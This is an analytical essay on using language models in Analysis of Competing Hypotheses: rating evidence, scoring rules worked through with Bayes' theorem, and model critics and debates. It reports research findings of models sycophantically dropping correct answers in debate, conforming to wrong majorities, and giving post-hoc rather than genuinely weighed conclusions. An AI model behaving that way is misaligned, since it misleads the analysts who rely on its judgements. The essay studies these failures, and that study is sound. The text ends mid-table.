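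| Exercise | Relevant and irrelevant reports | Clustering without a language model's judgement | Language model with evidence trees | Accepting every report (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the Crescent | 25 and 16 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Atlantic Storm | 65 and 46 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Manpad | 21 and 29 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Yousuf and colleagues call the improvement over clustering marginal, and it looks even smaller next to the last column. If the score treats relevant reports as the positive class, a program that accepted every report would have scored within 0.06 of the language model each time. The models were of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation and could take in only a little text at once, so the numbers are out of date. Irrelevant reports are still a problem, because once in the matrix they are rated like any others.

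Roberts had a related problem with his key assumptions tool, in which the analyst gives the model a finished report and the model lists the assumptions behind it. He tried it on a Strider Technologies report about North Korean IT workers. The report was too long for the model, so he split it into chunks and asked for the assumptions in each. The model listed 30 assumptions of "varying quality", and Roberts found that it often missed evidence in other parts of the report.

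Most of the samples on his slides aren't really assumptions. One is that North Korean IT workers use false identities and front companies to get into Western businesses, which is roughly what the report is meant to show. An assumption is something the argument depends on that nobody has checked, for example that the company records behind it name the real owners.

Splitting documents into chunks can also put duplicate evidence in the matrix. If two chunks describe the same event and the model never processes them together, it may enter the event as two separate items.

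### How well models rate a single cell

*Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) compared GPT-4's ratings with handcrafted ones in a historical case. On 3 July 1988, the captain of the American warship USS Vincennes had to judge whether an aircraft taking off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both military and civilian traffic, was an Iranian F-14 fighter about to attack or a civilian airliner. The aircraft was Iran Air flight 655, and the ship shot it down.

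An earlier paper broke the captain's problem into short statements and assigned a consistency rating to some pairs of them. Huntsman had GPT-4 rate the same pairs repeatedly and took the median for each. He lists the four pairs where the two sets of ratings differed most.

| One statement | The other statement | Huntsman's explanation of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft was an F-14 | It was taking off | They are obviously consistent, but the earlier paper treated them as inconsistent for technical reasons |
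| It intended to attack | It was taking off | The same |
| It intended to attack | It did not respond to verbal warnings on the distress frequencies | GPT-4 cited technical failures and misunderstandings as plausible |
| It was a commercial airliner | Nobody reported electronic emissions from it, though F-14s can fly without them | GPT-4 cited the navigation and communication signals that airliners send out |

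Huntsman considers GPT-4's rating better in all four cases and concludes that it outperformed an expert human. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because GPT-4 didn't correct a human misjudgement in the two pairs about taking off. Huntsman says the earlier paper recognised those statements as consistent but entered them otherwise to make its model work.

An attacking aircraft may well ignore warnings, so its silence is consistent with the attack hypothesis. A radio fault or a misunderstanding could also explain the silence. Those explanations make the silence less diagnostic, but they should affect the rating in the airliner's column. If GPT-4 changed its rating of the ignored warnings under the attack hypothesis because of them, it confused consistency with diagnosticity.

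For the remaining item, electronic emissions, GPT-4 does seem to have used relevant knowledge that the handcrafted rating left out. Airliners normally send out signals, so a report of no emissions is evidence against an airliner, but the aircraft was an airliner. A good rating can support the wrong hypothesis when the report is wrong or incomplete, which is why Heuer has the analyst question the critical items afterwards.

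Huntsman judged which ratings were better himself, without independent raters. GPT-4 may also have known the outcome, because the incident is famous and Huntsman's prompt included parts of the official investigation report as background. The captain had to rate the same evidence without knowing the outcome or having the report.

A test with known answers avoids both problems. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, began with random networks in which some pairs of statements agree, some conflict and the rest are unrelated. An algorithm then wrote statements with exactly those relations. For example, "the living room is hot" conflicts with "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold" and is unrelated to "the kitchen is bright". A model received the whole set in one prompt and had to recover the relation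 between every pair. The sets contained 5 to 23 statements, so the largest had 253 pairs.

When only about a fifth of the pairs were related, OpenAI's o1-mini had an average F1 score of 0.90 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B had 0.92. When about three quarters were related, their scores fell to 0.69 and 0.62. In the versions that added numerical uncertainty, Microsoft's small phi-4 scored around 0.4 or less at both proportions, but the uncertainty made little difference to the better models' scores. Some models also made up statements that weren't in the prompt, but they rarely did this. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 10 of 608 attempts. Huntsman and Thomas left such attempts out of the scores.

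Newer models would probably do better on statements this simple. But the drop between sparse and crowded sets matters for ACH because analysts choose items that bear on the hypotheses, so most cells in a useful matrix are related pairs. The test sentences also have clear logical relations, whereas a cell in an intelligence matrix often has no agreed answer.

#### Numbers in the cells

Heuer allows an analyst to fill the cells with probabilities, which is harder for a model than choosing "consistent" or "inconsistent". The evidence on whether models can do this is mostly indirect. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a benchmark of real biological hypotheses, each with a pool of experimental evidence. A model receives increasing amounts of the evidence and estimates how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Models could often tell the likelier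 hypotheses from the less likely ones, but their stated probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the hypotheses were true.

The researchers closed the calibration gap in an open model by training it with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, so the weakness isn't inherent. However, the benchmark measures the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence, and filling in a cell of Heuer's matrix requires the reverse, the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis.

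Models also respond unevenly to the quality of evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which included models as old as GPT-3.5, models were more confident and more accurate when given up-to-date or experimental evidence than when given dated or observational evidence. In some other comparisons, strong evidence helped less than the researchers expected.

#### Would the same model give the same ratings again?

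To handle variation between runs, Huntsman takes the median of many responses, usually 25 to 50 in his later work. An earlier experiment he describes collected 100 ratings, from 0 to 10, for each of several pairs of statements. GPT-4's ratings varied more for pairs whose relation was ambiguous, which he takes as a sign of more sophisticated judgement. He may be right, and if so the spread is worth keeping. The analyst should look at a cell that gets a 2 in some runs and an 8 in others, but a table of medians would show an unremarkable 5. Repetition also doesn't correct an error that the model makes every time.

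The layout of the prompt can matter more than its wording. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (July 2026) reports that ordinary paraphrases left probability estimates largely unchanged. Putting the evidence before the definitions of the possible states, with the same information in the prompt, lowered the two rates at which estimates counted as equivalent to 70.8% and 81.3%. The estimates did depend on the evidence, since they became clearly less accurate without it. But in roughly a fifth to a third of cases, they also depended on whether the evidence or the possible answers came first, an order that anyone writing an ACH prompt has to choose.

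### Turning the ratings into a ranking

Roberts's tool also departs from Heuer in its scoring, because a hypothesis gains points from evidence that is merely consistent with it. In his slides, Roberts quotes Heuer and Pherson's definition, in which ACH "proceeds by rejecting hypotheses rather than trying to confirm" the most likely one. Most of the trained British analysts counted both consistent and inconsistent evidence, as the tool does. Zhong and colleagues' ACH prompt in HypoArena is closer to Heuer's method. It tells the model to mark each cell as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable and to rank the hypotheses by inconsistency score.

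The choice of scoring rule can decide which hypothesis ranks first. Suppose someone has leaked a company's files. Hypothesis A is that a certain employee copied them, and hypothesis B is that someone else did. Both are equally likely at the start. Three colleagues each report that the employee was angry with the company, but building records show that the employee left before the files were copied.

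| Evidence | Score for A | Score for B | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First colleague's report | +4 | +1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2. Second colleague's report | +4 | +1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3. Third colleague's report | +4 | +1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4. Building records | -3 | +1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Adding up the scores puts A ahead by 9 to 4. Counting inconsistencies puts B ahead, because one item speaks against A and none against B. With Bayes' theorem, and assuming that the four items are independent under each hypothesis, the probability of B is

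(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.075 / 0.1262 = 59%

Now suppose that employees sometimes leave by a door without a card reader, or let a colleague use their card. The building records are then a little less surprising if A is true, so the analyst raises the probability of those records given A from 0.1 to 0.2. A now leads with 58%. Changing one of the eight cells has reversed the order, and the change is small enough that two careful analysts could easily disagree about it.

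Then it turns out that only one colleague had seen the employee angry and the other two were repeating the story. Items 1 to 3 are therefore one report. Counting it once gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for A and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for B, so B leads again with 65%.

| Situation | Total scores, A to B | Inconsistent items, A to B | Leader by Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent items | 9 to 4 | 1 to 0 | B, 59% |
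| The last probability for A rises to 0.2 | 9 to 4 | 1 to 0 | A, 58% |
| In addition, the three reports count as one | 1 to 2 | 1 to 0 | B, 65% |

(The scores from -5 to +5 stay the same throughout. If the model also raised the -3 to -2, A's total would go up by one.)

Most of the distortion in the totals came from the repeated report, which added 12 points to A instead of 4. The inconsistency count was unaffected because it ignores supporting evidence, but repeated contrary evidence can distort it. If three documents had copied the same building records, A would have had three inconsistencies from one fact.

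Addition isn't wrong in itself. If we take logarithms of Bayes' theorem, the multiplication turns into a sum:

log [P(A | E) / P(B | E)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + the sum over all items of log [P(item | A) / P(item | B)]

With the original numbers and natural logarithms, each colleague's report adds 0.47 in favour of A and the building records subtract 1.79. The three reports add up to 1.41, so the total favours B. A tool could therefore add scores correctly if each score measured how much better the item fits one hypothesis than the other. When a model gives +4 because a report "strongly supports" A, the score doesn't measure that difference in fit.

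Another problem is that the scale has limits. An item with zero probability under hypothesis A rules A out, regardless of the other evidence. But on a scale that stops at -5, two mildly supportive items at +3 each outweigh it. This is the strongest reason for Heuer's attention to evidence against a hypothesis.

Counting the minuses goes wrong in the opposite way, because it treats an awkward detail the same as a flat contradiction. It also favours vague hypotheses. "Someone else did it" is consistent with almost anything, so it collects few minuses. Bayes' theorem penalises a vague hypothesis, because the hypothesis spreads its probability over many possible observations and can't give each of them a high probability. The bias in counting minuses matters when a model writes the hypotheses, since the weaker models in HypoArena tended to write vague ones.

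Before relying on a ranking, an analyst should at least check whether several rows go back to one source and whether a small change in one cell would change which hypothesis ranks first. Bayes' theorem makes both problems visible but doesn't solve them. It requires probabilities precise enough to tell 0.1 from 0.2, and a poorly calibrated model can't reliably supply them. Sometimes the analyst should report that no hypothesis leads, as in an example from *GroundWork* (2026) where the evidence did not separate two rival judgements.

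### Leaving the ranking to software

Some developers let a model fill in the cells and leave the rest to ordinary code. *ACH-Grounding (suprathermal, GitHub)* describes an open-source program that works this way. The model, the user or both supply hypotheses and evidence. The model rates each pairing, and a fixed statistical routine turns the ratings into a likelihood score for each hypothesis. The developer reasons that models make errors on problems with many combinations, whereas each cell needs only a small, local judgement. Token use grows with the square of the combined number of hypotheses and evidence items, so the program suits a few hypotheses and a few valuable pieces of evidence.

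Some of the British analysts quietly overruled the ratings in their own matrices, which code can't do. The developer also claims that the design resists wrong observations and confirmation bias, but the page includes no test of either claim. Both are open to some doubt because the program feeds earlier hypotheses and evidence back into later queries, so an early mistake can influence many cells that look like separate judgements.

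Huntsman also leaves the last step to software, but his method, coherence-driven inference, drops the division into rows and columns. Hypotheses and evidence are all statements in one network. Each related pair has a weight between -1 (inconsistent) and +1 (consistent), and the software divides the statements into an accepted group and a rejected group. It looks for the division with the highest coherence:

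coherence = -(the sum of the weights of all pairs that the division separates)

Suppose statements a and b agree (+1) and c conflicts with both (-1 each). Separating c from a and b splits two conflicting pairs, for a coherence of 2. Separating b from a and c splits one agreeing pair and one conflicting pair, for a coherence of 0. The method can therefore reject a piece of evidence because it conflicts with everything else, which a standard ACH matrix cannot do.

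The formula can't determine which group is true, because swapping "accepted" and "rejected" leaves the coherence unchanged. Huntsman ran into this problem when he applied the method to the February 2025 Oval Office meeting between Presidents Trump and Zelenskyy. Models extracted the statements and rated their consistency, and he kept six about ending the war in Ukraine. The best division, with a coherence of 1.5, separated three statements in favour of diplomacy and an early ceasefire from three about Russia's record of breaking agreements. He then accepted one of the six as an observation, that Russia has occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and consistently broken agreements, which made the group containing it the accepted one.

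That may be a reasonable choice, but it means that a person settled the whole question by assigning the status of one statement. The method also doesn't prevent double counting. Three copies of a report agree with one another, and each conflicts with the rival hypothesis, so the copies raise the coherence of the division that favours them.

#### Analytica's comparison of three rules

Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026), in *Analytica*, report the largest test of how to combine uncertain judgements. Their system takes a claim about the future, for example that buying Nvidia's shares is the best strategy for the next year. A model splits it into smaller claims, such as that spending on AI equipment is rising, and may split those again. Agents with search tools then investigate the smallest claims and score each from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be true. The system uses one of three rules to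 combine these scores, level by level, into a score for the original claim.

- Under the linear rule, the model chooses a weight for each smaller claim, and the program computes P = β0 + β1P1 + β2P2 + … + βnPn, with every weight smaller than 1 in size.
- Under the logic rule, the model writes a formula with "and", "or" and "not". The program multiplies the probabilities for "A and B" and uses A + B - AB for "A or B".
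- Under the direct rule, which Cheng and colleagues call "vanilla", the model reads the reports on the smaller claims and simply states a new number.

The system, running on OpenAI's o3, was tested on 736 events from financial and prediction markets that resolved after the model's training data ended. An answer counted as correct if the model gave its highest number to the option that turned out best. Random answers were correct 48.1% of the time.

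| Tool for investigating claims | Without splitting | Direct rule | Logic rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic web search | 53.9% | 63.2% | 57.6% | 65.6% |
| Notebook for running code and analysing data | 62.0% | 68.9% | 62.8% | 70.1% |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 63.0% | 69.2% | 66.3% | 71.1% |

The linear rule scored highest with every tool, but the direct rule achieved about four fifths of the same gain, so splitting the question and investigating the parts improved accuracy more than the formula did. Splitting and investigating cost about 13 times as much as a plain web search with the linear rule. The extra spending doesn't fully explain the gain, since Forest of Thoughts, a rival method, cost twice as much again and reached only 60.7%.

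The formula made a clearer difference to repeatability. Cheng and colleagues ran 100 of the tasks ten times each and measured how much the results varied. With basic web search, the variance was 10.3 without splitting, 10.9 under the direct rule and 6.5 under the linear rule. The pattern was the same with the other two tools. Splitting apparently doesn't make results more repeatable when the model chooses the final number itself after reading its notes.

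The linear rule is steadier because random errors in the parts tend to cancel out. If n claims have equal weight, each estimate has variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × [1/n + (1 - 1/n) × ρ]

With ten independent claims, the variance of their average falls to a tenth of σ². With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.55 of σ², and adding more claims hardly lowers it further. Cheng and colleagues instruct the model to look for independent claims but acknowledge that they can't guarantee independence. This is the same problem as with the three colleagues, but it is harder to see because the claims are about different things. Rising AI spending and strong demand for chips sound like two reasons to buy Nvidia's shares, but they may be largely the same reason.

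Steadiness also conflicts with Heuer's principle. Cheng and colleagues want a rule in which no single input can have an outsized effect, which makes sense when any input might be noise, but Heuer wants one clear contradiction to be able to rule out a hypothesis. If ten claims are averaged with a weight of 0.1 each, proving one false lowers the result by at most 0.1, even if the whole argument depended on it. The logic rule can express that dependence, because a zero anywhere in a chain of "and" makes the result zero, but it also suffered most from errors. Market forecasts usually depend on many weak influences, which suits averaging. The results don't show that averaging would work as well on a question like the Indian nuclear test, where a single satellite image might settle the matter.

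To test how robust each rule was, Cheng and colleagues also replaced some of the numbers with random values or with their opposites. Accuracy fell sharply under the logic rule, held up well under the linear rule, and barely changed under the direct rule. They explain the direct rule's result by saying that the model relied mainly on the written reports and not on the numbers. An analyst who corrected a wrong score in such a table would therefore have little effect on the conclusion.

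## Language models as devil's advocates

Once the matrix has produced a leading hypothesis, someone should argue against it. People often do this badly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), about an AI critic for novice designers, cites research in which people assigned to play devil's advocate struggled to argue points they did not believe, so their objections were superficial. A language model will argue either side of a question as often as the analyst likes, and it has no standing with colleagues to lose. But it will argue just as fluently against a correct judgement, so the analyst needs to know how often its objections mislead and how often they help.

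### Counting corrected and spoiled judgements

To find out, a researcher can take questions with known answers and compare the judgements before and after the criticism. Suppose a share p of the first judgements is right, and the criticism corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 - p) × c - p × s

In this invented example, a devil's advocate corrects 40% of wrong judgements and makes 20% of right ones wrong. Three analysts of different ability each use it on 100 questions.

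| Right at first | Corrected | Spoiled | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 60 |
| 70 | 12 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 68 |
| 90 | 4 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 76 |

The advocate helps the weakest analyst and harms the other two. Its benefits and harms balance when an analyst's accuracy is p = c / (c + s), here 67%, so anyone who is right more often than that is better off without it. A test that included only wrong judgements would have shown a 40% success rate and no harm.

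If some errors matter more than others, the counts need weights. For the middle analyst, the advocate would be worth using if each correction counted twice as much as each spoiled judgement (24 against 14). The test also needs a control in which the model reconsiders without being told to criticise, because some answers change from one run to the next anyway.

### Four ways to arrange the criticism

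What a critic can find depends on its training and on what it has in its input.

| Arrangement | What it can find | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model criticises its own answer in the same conversation | Slips that a second reading exposes, such as a conclusion that contradicts the matrix | Mistaken assumptions in its earlier text, which is still part of the input |
| A fresh copy of the model receives only the judgement and the evidence | Steps that the evidence does not support, because the copy lacks the working that led up to them | Facts and hypotheses that this model regularly overlooks |
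| A different model receives the same material | Some of what the first model regularly overlooks | Gaps that both models have because they learned from similar texts |
| Two models argue opposite sides before a judge | Evidence for each side that a one-sided account would leave out | A third explanation that neither side defends, and false claims that the judge can't check |

No arrangement recovers evidence that never reached the critic. Roberts's key assumptions tool had this problem when it processed a long report in chunks.

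### When a model criticises its own answer

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without outside help. In the SAT questions, a model must find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, so it can check a solution piece by piece. BBEH has hard reasoning puzzles, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has expert-level exam questions. In the middle three columns, the first number is the percentage of all questions on which revision corrected a wrong answer, and the second is the percentage on which it made a right answer wrong.

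| Model | SAT | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice | Share of right HLE answers spoiled (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 9.0 / 6.0 | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 8.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.0 / 8.5 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 15.5 / 8.5 | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for SAT and BBEH, 2.5 for HLE) | 3.0 / 0 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 | 27% |

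Every model's accuracy on the exam questions rose, by 1 to 7 percentage points, but four of the five gave up more than half of the answers they had initially got right. Those four had each answered at most 16.5% of the questions correctly at first, so many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Gemini Pro, which started at 34%, gave up about a quarter of its right answers.

Self-criticism worked far better on SAT, where the models changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. An intelligence judgement is more like the BBEH and HLE questions, because no simple check can confirm it. The prompts may also explain part of the difference. On SAT the model only had to revisit its answer, whereas on BBEH and HLE it first had to write a critique. Being told to criticise may itself lead a model to drop correct answers, and these results can't separate that effect from the difficulty of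 the questions.

A clearer example of a model criticizing because it was told to comes from Codenames, a word-association game. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other models didn't do this. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes equally indiscriminate doubt in AI agents that estimated their own chances of success. Their confidence fell by about as much when the work had succeeded as when it had failed, so the drop had no diagnostic value.

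#### A premortem in one prompt

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested a premortem along with 36 other additions to a plain forecasting prompt. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, forecast 100 yes-or-no events. The Brier score measured their error as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

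The premortem changed the Brier score by -0.008, self-critique by -0.004 and a simulated debate by -0.003, and none of these differences was statistically significant. For the premortem, the 95% interval runs from about -0.019 to +0.003 (own arithmetic), so a modest benefit is still possible. A premortem might also alert an analyst to a cause of failure without changing the model's probability much, and the Brier score wouldn't measure that. Two other prompts, one asking for Bayesian reasoning (+0.030) and one called Propose-Evaluate-Select (+0.033), clearly made the forecasts worse.

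These models are old and did not write out long reasoning before answering. A second study added o1 and o1-mini, which do, and again no prompt reliably improved accuracy.

### Can a fresh critic find the weak points?

A useful critic has to attack the points on which the judgement depends. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify those points in advance. It defines a crux as a question on which a model's separate forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

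For each of 59 college basketball games, a small GPT-5.4 model wrote nine forecasts from a fixed set of scouting reports. The researchers compared the forecasts in pairs to find the cruxes, the questions on which they differed. Separately, the same model read all the reports and predicted the cruxes. Software grouped questions that meant the same thing and counted the groups containing both predicted and actual cruxes.

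Only 13.4% of the groups contained both "predicted" and "actual" labels. Shuffling the labels at random would have given 39.2%, so the predictions did worse than chance. On 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, the share was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% for shuffled labels, but in that test the predicting model had not seen the web pages that the forecasts drew on.

For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted a dispute about whether free throws would be decisive. One point on which the forecasts actually differed was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The predicted question would fit almost any basketball game, and a critic that just lists reasons why a judgement might be wrong will probably raise similarly generic objections. Vagueness was only part of the problem. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the gap by about a third,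 but only because the chance figure fell.

The predicting model had no forecast to criticise, which makes its task harder than a devil's advocate's. When a model could read one finished forecast, the overlap on the basketball games was 18.8%, much closer to chance (25.1%). Hiding the original working from a fresh copy therefore involves a trade-off, because it keeps the critic from repeating the original assumptions but also removes clues about where the judgement is fragile. Not knowing that the work is its own doesn't necessarily make a fresh copy stricter, either. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* concludes that the agents' preference for their own output doesn't explain their overconfidence.

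Using a different model did not solve the problem either. Reber and colleagues tried every combination of three predicting models and three models that extracted the actual cruxes, with three levels of strictness for counting a match. All 27 results were below chance. Models were at most marginally better at predicting their own cruxes than another model's. Shared blind spots would explain this, but the weakness may simply be common to small models. The researchers also counted trivial and important cruxes equally.

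There is still a case for telling models to criticise. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) found that 15 models were much less likely to criticise a faulty premise on their own than when told to look for one. Without that instruction, OpenAI's o4-mini criticised faulty premises only 4% of the time. The instruction can therefore bring out objections that a model is able to make but otherwise might not. To judge whether it is worth giving, one would also have to count how many objections to sound premises it produces.

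### Models arguing with one another

A debate can fail because the models agree too soon. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) measured how often debaters abandoned correct answers during a disagreement and attributed the collapse of debates to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. It also reported that any gains from debate were modest for the extra computing.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a simple model of when discussion helps. In their model, a group can overturn a wrong initial majority only if its members withhold dissent less often than a critical rate:

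c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here γ is the net rate at which members correct themselves, and a is the rate at which they come to believe an answer because they have stated it. With invented rates of 0.2 for γ and 0.3 for a, the critical rate of withholding disagreement is 40%. Above that rate, discussion won't correct the group's errors. Mansuri and colleagues found that discussion helped less as withholding increased, as the model predicts, and that instructing agents not to withhold dissent increased the benefit.

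A dissenter's arguments may matter less than one would hope. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a model saw answers from three other agents. When all three gave the same wrong answer and their messages appeared as the output of a tool, the model went along with it 97.75% of the time. That rate fell to 44.25% when one of the three instead argued for the right answer, to 55.25% when the dissenter named the right answer without arguing for it, and to 67.5% when the dissenter argued for it badly.

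A model asked for five objections when it has two good ones may therefore weaken its own case, at least with another model as the reader. More worryingly, if a bare assertion of the right answer has so much influence, a bare assertion of a wrong one might too. The experiment didn't test this, because its dissenter was always right.

Assigning each model a side for the whole debate prevents it from conceding, but then one model always argues for the wrong side, and the outcome depends entirely on the judge. Some debates in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* had a judge, a Qwen3-32B model, but they provide little evidence about fixed sides because the debaters could change their answers. The closest favourable result comes from *DEBATE* (2024), in which one agent had instructions to criticise the other agents' assessments of a text. The system did substantially better than earlier methods on two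 benchmarks for evaluating text. Assessing a summary is easier than judging a government's intentions, because everything needed to assess the summary is available.

### Adding an AI advocate to a human group

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first controlled experiments with people. The 350 participants, in 120 groups of two or three, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each participant made a prediction, saw the recommendation of a statistical program called RiskComp, discussed the case with their group and then predicted again. The majority prediction became the group's decision.

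The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences. The model was right in 66% of test cases overall but only 48% of cases involving those defendants.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one run by GPT-3.5, which opposed either RiskComp's recommendation or the group's initial majority. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. The interactive version replied only when it judged that a message both analysed the case and agreed with the view it opposed.

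Only the interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp significantly raised accuracy, by 0.135 on a standardised scale (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because with four advocates compared against the control group, the chance of at least one such result by luck is nearly one in five if the comparisons are independent. The benefit also came mainly from ordinary cases and was not reliable for the defendants missing from RiskComp's training data, for whom the groups most needed a critic. The advocate had RiskComp's recommendation but no information about how the researchers had trained it.

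Opposing the majority had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments weren't persuasive enough or that the challenge made people less willing to talk. Some participants also got tired of the advocate repeating itself.

The groups with the most accurate decisions thought they had performed worst and gave their teammates lower ratings. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether an advocate works, which limits what we can learn from later experiments. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) placed 96 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. A model that posted counterarguments every eight turns improved the atmosphere and satisfaction. In another version, the junior could also send the model a private objection, which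 it rephrased and posted as its own. Juniors then participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The study didn't measure whether decisions were correct, so it can't show how many judgements the model corrected or spoiled.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports mixed reactions to an AI devil's advocate in its interviews. One junior was relieved that "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the group might as well save its energy and decide without AI if the outcome was the same either way.

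### Does it matter that the advocate doesn't mean it?

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued for decades that an assigned devil's advocate is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. She describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four discussed compensation for an injury by computer, and everyone initially favoured a low sum. The participants didn't know that the messages they received were scripted. In some groups, one member argued for a high sum, either as a personal opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with identical arguments in both cases.

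Participants who faced the genuine dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons why their initial view was right.

In a second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared genuine dissent with three kinds of assigned advocate. The group knew that the advocate believed the assigned position, knew that the advocate rejected it, or did not know the advocate's view. What the group knew about the advocate's view made no difference. Only genuine dissent led people to propose more and better solutions to the management problem they had discussed.

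Other research supports the ranking. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, real differences of opinion did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search for information. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found that prior disagreement helped groups solve problems that required them to pool information, even if nobody started with the right answer. But an assigned advocate may still be better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

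In Nemeth's experiments, assigned advocates and sincere dissenters used the same words, so the results don't show that assigned advocates offer worse arguments. She accepts this in an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, where she attributes the effect to the dissenter's belief and not to the information. Her second experiment makes that explanation doubtful, since an advocate whom everyone knew to be sincere had no more effect than the others. That result fits better with her other suggestion, that people respond differently to someone who has been asked to object, partly because they can't persuade a person who is playing a part.

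A language model given the role is in the same position. It has no stake in either side, and the analyst who wrote the prompt knows it objects because it was told to. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the advocate even appeared on screen as a red skull. Some designers hide the assignment. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) prompts a model to challenge a group's favourite job applicant without revealing what kind of intervention it is making. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) privately instructs a model to oppose the previous message and not to mention the assignment. If Nemeth is right about the listener, hiding the role could give an objection more force, but it would also withhold information the listener should take into account.

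A model that always objects when told to is as likely to object to a right judgement as to a wrong one, so the fact that it objected has a diagnosticity of 1. Disagreement that the model was not told to produce is more informative, because it depends on how the model read the evidence. If an analyst runs the same question nine times and two runs favour another hypothesis, those two are the nearest thing a model has to authentic dissent. They are weaker evidence than two dissenting colleagues, because all nine runs share one model's training.

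The obvious reply to Nemeth is that an argument's worth does not depend on its author's sincerity. If a model's objection is that the suspected employee left the building before anyone copied the files, the building records are just as damaging to the case against the employee whether or not the objection is sincere. I think this reply is right about the argument, and an analyst using a model can sensibly ignore how strongly it objects and check each fact it cites.

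However, the reply depends on readers weighing arguments on their merits. Nemeth's participants reacted differently to identical words, and the model in *Not Just RLHF* was influenced more by the answer a dissenter named than by the reasons for it. The reply also leaves out how making an argument affects the person who makes it. Nemeth told Schlitz about an investment firm whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. She considers this close to genuine dissent because the writers stimulate their own thinking. A model could write the memo in a minute, but the staff would then miss those days of thinking.

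## Were the alternatives weighed or added afterwards?

A model weighed a rival hypothesis if different evidence about that rival would have changed the model's conclusion in the way the stated comparison implies. If the model would have reached the same conclusion whatever that evidence showed, the rival is a post-hoc alternative, even if the table covers it in detail.

In the leaked-files example, the building records make B (someone else copied the files) more likely than A (the employee did), by 59% to 41%. Suppose the records had instead shown the employee in the building at the time, and that this was equally likely under both hypotheses. The records would then favor neither hypothesis, and the three colleagues' reports would make A 80% likely. A model that weighed the hypotheses with those ratings should switch to A. If it still names B, its answer is based on something other than those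 ratings.

A tester can change the evidence and have the model redo the table, or keep the evidence and change a rating in the finished table. Together, the results can help show whether the model weighed the alternatives or added them afterwards.

| Does the conclusion respond to changed evidence? | Does it respond to a changed rating? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
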